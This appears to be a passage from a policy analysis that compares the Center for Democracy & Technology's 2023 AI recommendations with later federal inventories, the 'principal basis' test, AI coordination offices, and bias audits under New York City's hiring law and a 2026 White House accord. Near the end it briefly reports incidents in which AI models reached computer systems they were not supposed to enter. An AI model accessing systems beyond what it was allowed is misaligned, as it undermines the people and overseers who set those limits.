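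The addition would not have helped the tenants in CDT's example. The memo's safeguards did not apply to the cameras in that case because local housing authorities had bought them with grants.

### One list of federal AI

In July 2023, CDT called a single, machine-readable inventory a "small but important" improvement. In December, it cited Stanford scholars' review of 220 agencies, which found that about three-quarters of those potentially required to publish an inventory had not. CDT's own review found that entries ranged from one line to several sentences and often did not make clear what a system did or whom it affected.

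OMB published combined inventories for 2024 and 2025 on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. This closely matches CDT's request, but it is weak evidence of CDT's influence. The government was already combining agencies' lists on a website by December 2023, when CDT asked OMB to make the practice mandatory.

The combined file makes it much easier to see what agencies report:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
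|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI reported | About 2,130 | More than 3,600 |
| Uses flagged as risky | 351 "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" | 445 "high-impact" |
| Share flagged | 16.5% | 12.3% |

These Brookings figures show a 69% rise in one year. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the analysis, told FedScoop that the increase probably reflected both better reporting and real growth, "and also NASA." Without NASA, the government would still have added about 1,000 uses. Nearly 60% of the uses with a reported status were pilots or were not yet in service.

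The inventory also leaves out the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and any AI that the Department of Government Efficiency deployed. CDT had suggested listing sensitive uses in a classified annex that congressional committees and other overseers could read.

### Does federal buying change private practice?

CDT argued that strict federal rules would improve AI well beyond the government, because agencies would require better practices from their vendors and those practices would become normal across the industry. This is plausible, since a company that has to test its software for bias before selling it to an agency may find it cheaper to sell the same version to everyone. CDT also expected states and cities to copy federal rules.

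CDT gave no example of this happening with AI. The government is in a position to influence vendors, since contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed systems for which agencies gave details, according to Brookings. But M-24-10 only recommended contract terms, and it asked agencies to seek voluntary changes from existing vendors. Every expert on federal purchasing whom CDT interviewed for a 2023 report doubted that agencies were making serious plans to monitor AI after buying it. Without monitoring, vendors have little reason to change their products for the government, let alone for other customers.

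Trump's officials also seem to believe that the government can influence AI through what it buys. Brookings describes an executive order that threatens to withhold federal business from AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas." The order shows a risk in CDT's strategy, since each new administration can use the same contracts to promote different norms, though it doesn't show that such pressure works.

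### The "principal basis" test

Under both memos, whether the strictest safeguards apply depends largely on how much an agency relies on AI. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* quotes the current rule, which counts AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on things such as someone's civil rights.

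Suppose software scores benefit claims for signs of fraud, and an employee decides which claims to investigate. If she picks the claims with the highest scores, the software is clearly a principal basis for her decisions. If she also reads each file before deciding, her agency can argue that the software is not a principal basis, even though she might never have opened the file without the score.

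Brookings treats this test as a change made under Trump, but Young had already used it in 2024. She also listed uses that agencies had to presume risky if AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, unless a documented risk assessment showed otherwise. Brookings also words the test as "*the* principal basis" rather than "a principal basis." A decision can have several principal bases, so an agency that reads the rule this way applies a narrower test than OMB wrote.

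Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those flagged as risky in 2024, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Some of the downgraded systems help FBI field offices sort threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency justified the change by saying that AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses that were not flagged in 2024 were labeled high-impact in 2025.

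Among the uses that Brookings could match, most labels therefore survived the change of administration. The larger problem may be that agencies apply the test differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the high-impact label when AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, part of the same department, kept the label on systems that it said were not the "sole basis." Two offices in the Department of Justice differently classified what appears to be the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has been linked to decisions about early release. The Federation of American Scientists has warned that federal governance of AI could fragment and leave people with uneven protection.

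Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would be harder to evade but would cover many more systems, including some that barely affect the decision. CDT faced the same tradeoff in defining AI.

### The April 2026 deadline

According to Brookings, more than 85% of the high-impact systems that agencies were already using in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Those systems were not necessarily unsafe, because Brookings counted a safeguard as missing if an agency had marked it "in process," and an agency may have tested a system without reporting the results. But the public cannot check safeguards that agencies do not disclose. Friedler said that the Department of Veterans Affairs published less in 2025 than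 in 2024 about how it protected veterans, which left her less confident in its systems.

Agencies had until early April 2026 to make certain high-impact uses of AI meet the minimum safeguards or end those uses. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around that time. Some added detail, and in some cases agencies removed the high-impact label, which also removes the duty to apply the safeguards. In the combined inventory, 110 uses have a new classification for systems that an agency presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not.

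Some of those decisions may well be right, but outsiders will struggle to tell because several agencies do not give each system a permanent identification number. If a system's name changes between yearly lists, outsiders can lose track of it.

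## Who should coordinate AI policy and who should audit AI systems

Federal offices apply the same AI rules differently, and outsiders often cannot check which office is right. CDT's recommendations on coordination and auditing addressed these problems.

### A czar first, then an office

CDT wanted existing agencies to have more money, more expertise and better coordination, and did not ask for a single AI regulator. Each agency would keep enforcing the law in its own field, as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission does in hiring.

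Congress had already created one coordinating body, the National AI Initiative Office, in a January 2021 defense law. The office is part of OSTP and works mainly on research policy, though its duties include regular public outreach. CDT wanted the office to have more resources so that it could "reach its potential".

CDT also asked the administration to take a position on whether the White House needed a formal AI coordinator. In the short term, the coordinator could be an "AI policy czar", an official the president picks to lead on one issue. Later, Congress could create an office modeled on that of the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity strategy and coordinates the agencies that carry it out.

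CDT liked the cyber office because it had its own staff and budget, and because its mandate from Congress gave it some security. A czar has influence only while the president is interested, and the next president can leave the job empty. Closing an office that Congress created normally takes another law.

The cyber office's record mostly supports CDT's position. The office outlasted the Biden administration, and the Senate confirmed a new director, Sean Cairncross, in August 2025. But it had no permanent director from February to December 2023, the period in which CDT wrote.

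The National AI Initiative Office is a less encouraging example because it shows that a law can keep an office open without making it influential. The same defense law created both offices, yet CDT was asking for more support for the AI office two and a half years later.

CDT also wanted any new office to be explicitly required to advance responsible AI and focus on civil rights. Such a duty might matter because a president can repurpose an office, as happened to the US Digital Service, another team CDT hoped to strengthen. The Obama White House set it up in 2014 to improve government technology. On 20 January 2025, Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service and made it the home of the Department of Government Efficiency, whose secretive use of AI soon alarmed CDT. A duty written into law would have been harder to set aside, though CDT did not say who could enforce it.

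### Who coordinates AI policy now

In Executive Order 14110, Biden created a White House AI Council of cabinet secretaries and other senior officials, chaired by his deputy chief of staff for policy. That gave the council access to the president, but it had no staff guaranteed by law. It also had no separate civil rights duty of the kind CDT wanted, although civil rights was one of the order's eight guiding principles. The council lost its legal basis when Trump revoked the order.

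Biden's order also led each major agency to appoint a chief AI officer. In March 2025, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) urged Trump to keep these officers, along with their joint council and the agencies' AI governance boards, and OMB's April memo kept all three. CDT cited a February FedScoop article that also supported keeping the officers. The administration had its own reason to keep them, since it wanted them to promote the use of AI.

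The survival of the chief AI officers complicates CDT's case for a statutory office. Congress had not required agencies to have them, yet they outlasted the executive order because a new administration found them useful. Without a statute, though, an administration that no longer wants them could eliminate them.

In December 2024, Trump also chose a czar, the venture capitalist David Sacks, to lead on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks served as a special government employee, a status that normally limits someone to 130 days of work a year. His role resembled CDT's short-term option, but without the focus on civil rights.

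By late 2026, a task force called the Super Intelligence Force had taken on much of the work with leading AI companies. It adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It also told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists three vice chairs: Emil Michael, who became the Pentagon's technology chief in 2025; Scott Kupor, who took over the Office of Personnel Management that year; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, joined them at a meeting with companies in December.

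None of these officials is known mainly for civil rights work, though in 2023 CDT praised the Federal Trade Commission, among other agencies, for acting on harmful AI. With an intelligence chief in charge, the task force seems likely to focus mostly on security.

### What makes an assessment an audit

In an independent audit, someone who neither built nor uses an AI system judges it against stated criteria. A company that tests its own system is doing a self-assessment. It may test the system very well, but it chooses what to test and what to disclose.

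CDT also warned about frameworks that produce only an assurance that a system is fit for purpose, "without explanation of how it was tested". An outside auditor could also give such an assurance, so it is not enough for auditors to be independent.

CDT wanted audits to cover safety and effectiveness, transparency, discrimination, privacy and security. It thought audits mattered most where a system could deny someone an important opportunity, such as a job or a home. Congress could require them, but CDT thought agencies could start by issuing guidance under their existing powers.

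Suitable auditors are hard to find. Academics and civil society groups may be independent, but they often lack the money and staff for rigorous audits. Companies know their own systems best, and the professional firms they hire can see confidential information, but neither is truly independent. CDT suggested that a good audit might need both a professional firm to examine the confidential material and independent experts to contribute to the audit and check the firm's work.

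### One hiring tool, several auditors

Suppose a vendor sells software that scores résumés, and an employer interviews everyone who scores above a cutoff. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 300 men and 210 women get interviews, the selection rates are 30% and 21%. The *impact ratio*, the women's rate divided by the men's, is 0.70. Federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that a ratio below 0.80 suggested possible discrimination.

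The vendor is in the best position to find the cause. It might discover that the software marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which are more common among women who have cared for children. It could then fix the problem, or say nothing and keep selling the product.

An auditing firm hired by the vendor could see the same records. But the vendor might ask the firm to combine data from all its customers, which might produce an acceptable overall ratio of 0.85. The firm's report would be accurate, but the women who applied to this employer would learn nothing from it. A firm that insisted on a broader audit might not get next year's contract.

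University researchers could test the system without the vendor's permission by sending the employer pairs of fictional résumés that differ only in an employment gap. If the résumés with gaps did worse, that would be good evidence that the gaps were the cause. However, the researchers would need to send many applications, and they could detect only the problems they thought to test for.

Under CDT's combined approach, disability groups and other outsiders would help choose the questions before the firm analyzed the vendor's records. Those groups might ask what happens to applicants with employment gaps caused by illness. Employers rarely have reliable data on applicants' disabilities, so the firm would need a test other than calculating another ratio, perhaps one using fictional résumés. Independent statisticians could check the results.

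This would be a better audit than any of the others, but CDT did not say who would pay the outside experts or how much confidential material they could see. If they saw only the firm's summary, they could do little to check its work.

An audit of a hiring tool ran into similar problems. The company pymetrics, which sold games that employers used to screen job applicants, gave researchers at Northeastern University access to its code and paid for their audit. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) reported in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that the company had put its promised protections against discrimination in place. But pymetrics employees co-wrote the paper, and the audit did not test whether the games picked better workers. The researchers got access by agreement with the company they were auditing, which is the tradeoff CDT described.

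### Who writes the standards

Every auditor in the hiring example needs to know how large a gap is too large. An auditor can calculate that the ratio is 0.70, but deciding whether 0.80 would be acceptable takes a value judgment. CDT thought auditing standards contain such judgments, so it wanted technical experts, civil liberties specialists and the people affected by AI to help write them, rather than companies alone.

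CDT expected standards to give more weight to harms that are easy to measure, such as financial losses and physical injuries, than to harms to privacy, dignity, reputation and economic opportunity. The hiring example only partly fits this prediction, because a lost interview is a lost economic opportunity that is easy to count. But lost interviews are easiest to count for groups that employers already keep data on, so an auditor may catch a gap between men and women and miss one that affects disabled applicants.

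CDT suggested that NIST work with civil society on sector-specific guides to its AI Risk Management Framework. Different laws apply to a bank and a school, so the same audit might not suit both. Government would also have to make it easier for small groups to participate, because a disability charity, unlike a large company, usually cannot send staff to years of standards meetings.

In March 2025, CDT was still complaining that such processes too often crowded out civil society. It added that there can be several ways to measure a quality such as fairness, and each supports a different interpretation of how well a system performs. An auditor who chooses the measure can therefore influence the audit's result before testing starts.

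CDT has continued to work on auditing. In an August 2025 email to supporters, CDT (2025) promoted a report on AI assurance that it had published with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization. The email described assurance as "a new field focused on ensuring AI works the way it's intended." That is narrower than what CDT wanted from audits in 2023, because a system can work as intended and still harm people, as Arkansas's formula may have done. But one line in an email is not good evidence that CDT has changed its position.

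### What happened when New York required audits

The Commerce Department came close to CDT's position in March 2024. In its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, recommended that the government develop guidelines for auditors and require independent evaluations of high-risk AI where needed. It also recommended more federal support for the people and tools that such evaluations need. If CDT influenced these recommendations, it was probably through its June 2023 comments to NTIA rather than its July letter to OSTP.

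New York City went further on 5 July 2023, two days before CDT sent its letter, when it began enforcing a law on automated hiring tools. Employers covered by the law cannot use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor cannot have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but either one can pay for the audit.

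The audits compare results by sex, race and ethnicity. They do not have to cover age or disability, and a tool does not have to pass. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help a rejected applicant who sues.

Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to applicants. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used automated tools, and the law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgment or weighs heavily in the decision. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test, much as federal agencies decide whether AI is a principal basis for a decision.

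Enforcement was weak as well. The city agency responsible for the law reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that its auditors had found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

New York's experience supports CDT's view that audits need clear standards and capable auditors. It also reveals a gap in CDT's letter, which says little about what should happen after an audit. A regulator has to find the employers who skip audits, and someone has to act on bad results. Federal agencies have become less likely to act in cases like the résumé example, because Trump told them in April 2025 to give low priority to enforcing rules against policies that produce unequal results without intentional discrimination.

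### Six AI companies agree to hire auditors

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: internal controls on advanced models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three layers. The accord is voluntary, but Trump called it morally binding. He also said that AI companies should police themselves.

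In December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for the board committees to meet by then. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

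| | CDT's 2023 proposal | New York City's hiring law | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor | Not settled | Employer or vendor | AI company |
| Who sets the criteria | An open process that includes civil society | The city | Mainly the companies |
| What the auditor examines | Safety, discrimination, privacy, security and transparency | Differences by sex, race and ethnicity | Whether the company's safety controls work |
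| Who receives the results | Not specified | The public, in summary | A committee of the company's board |
| Is it mandatory? | Preferably, through legislation | Yes | No |

The accord adopts part of CDT's idea. Outside auditors will examine some of the world's most powerful AI systems and report to independent board members as well as to managers. Reporting to the board could help an auditor whose findings embarrass a system's developers.

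But the six companies are relying on the kind of auditor whose independence CDT doubted, without the outside experts who were supposed to check the work. The companies also plan to meet regularly to develop safety standards, a job CDT had warned against leaving to them. The minimum standards are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so a company may hire its auditor before deciding which standards the auditor should apply.

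Some auditors have also criticized the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that it does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent reviews of auditors' work. Her firm sells AI audits and could benefit from such rules, but her criticism is sound. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would also keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

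Desai's proposals would solve only part of the problem CDT raises. She thinks good audits need both technical specialists and professionals who know how to examine a company's controls, and this mix would improve expertise. But she writes mainly about what boards, regulators and customers need from a report, and gives the people affected by AI no role in choosing what auditors examine. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, makes a broader criticism in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), arguing that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

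Mascellino lists the risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that unexpectedly break into computer systems, but not discrimination or wrongly denied benefits. The listed risks are serious, and several of the companies had recently disclosed incidents in which models reached systems they were not supposed to enter.

The accord also concerns the companies that build advanced models, but many of the harms CDT described happen when someone else uses a model. For example, an employer could build a résumé screener on a model from one of the six companies. The developer's auditor might correctly find that every safety control worked, even though no one had tested whether the screener treated women fairly.
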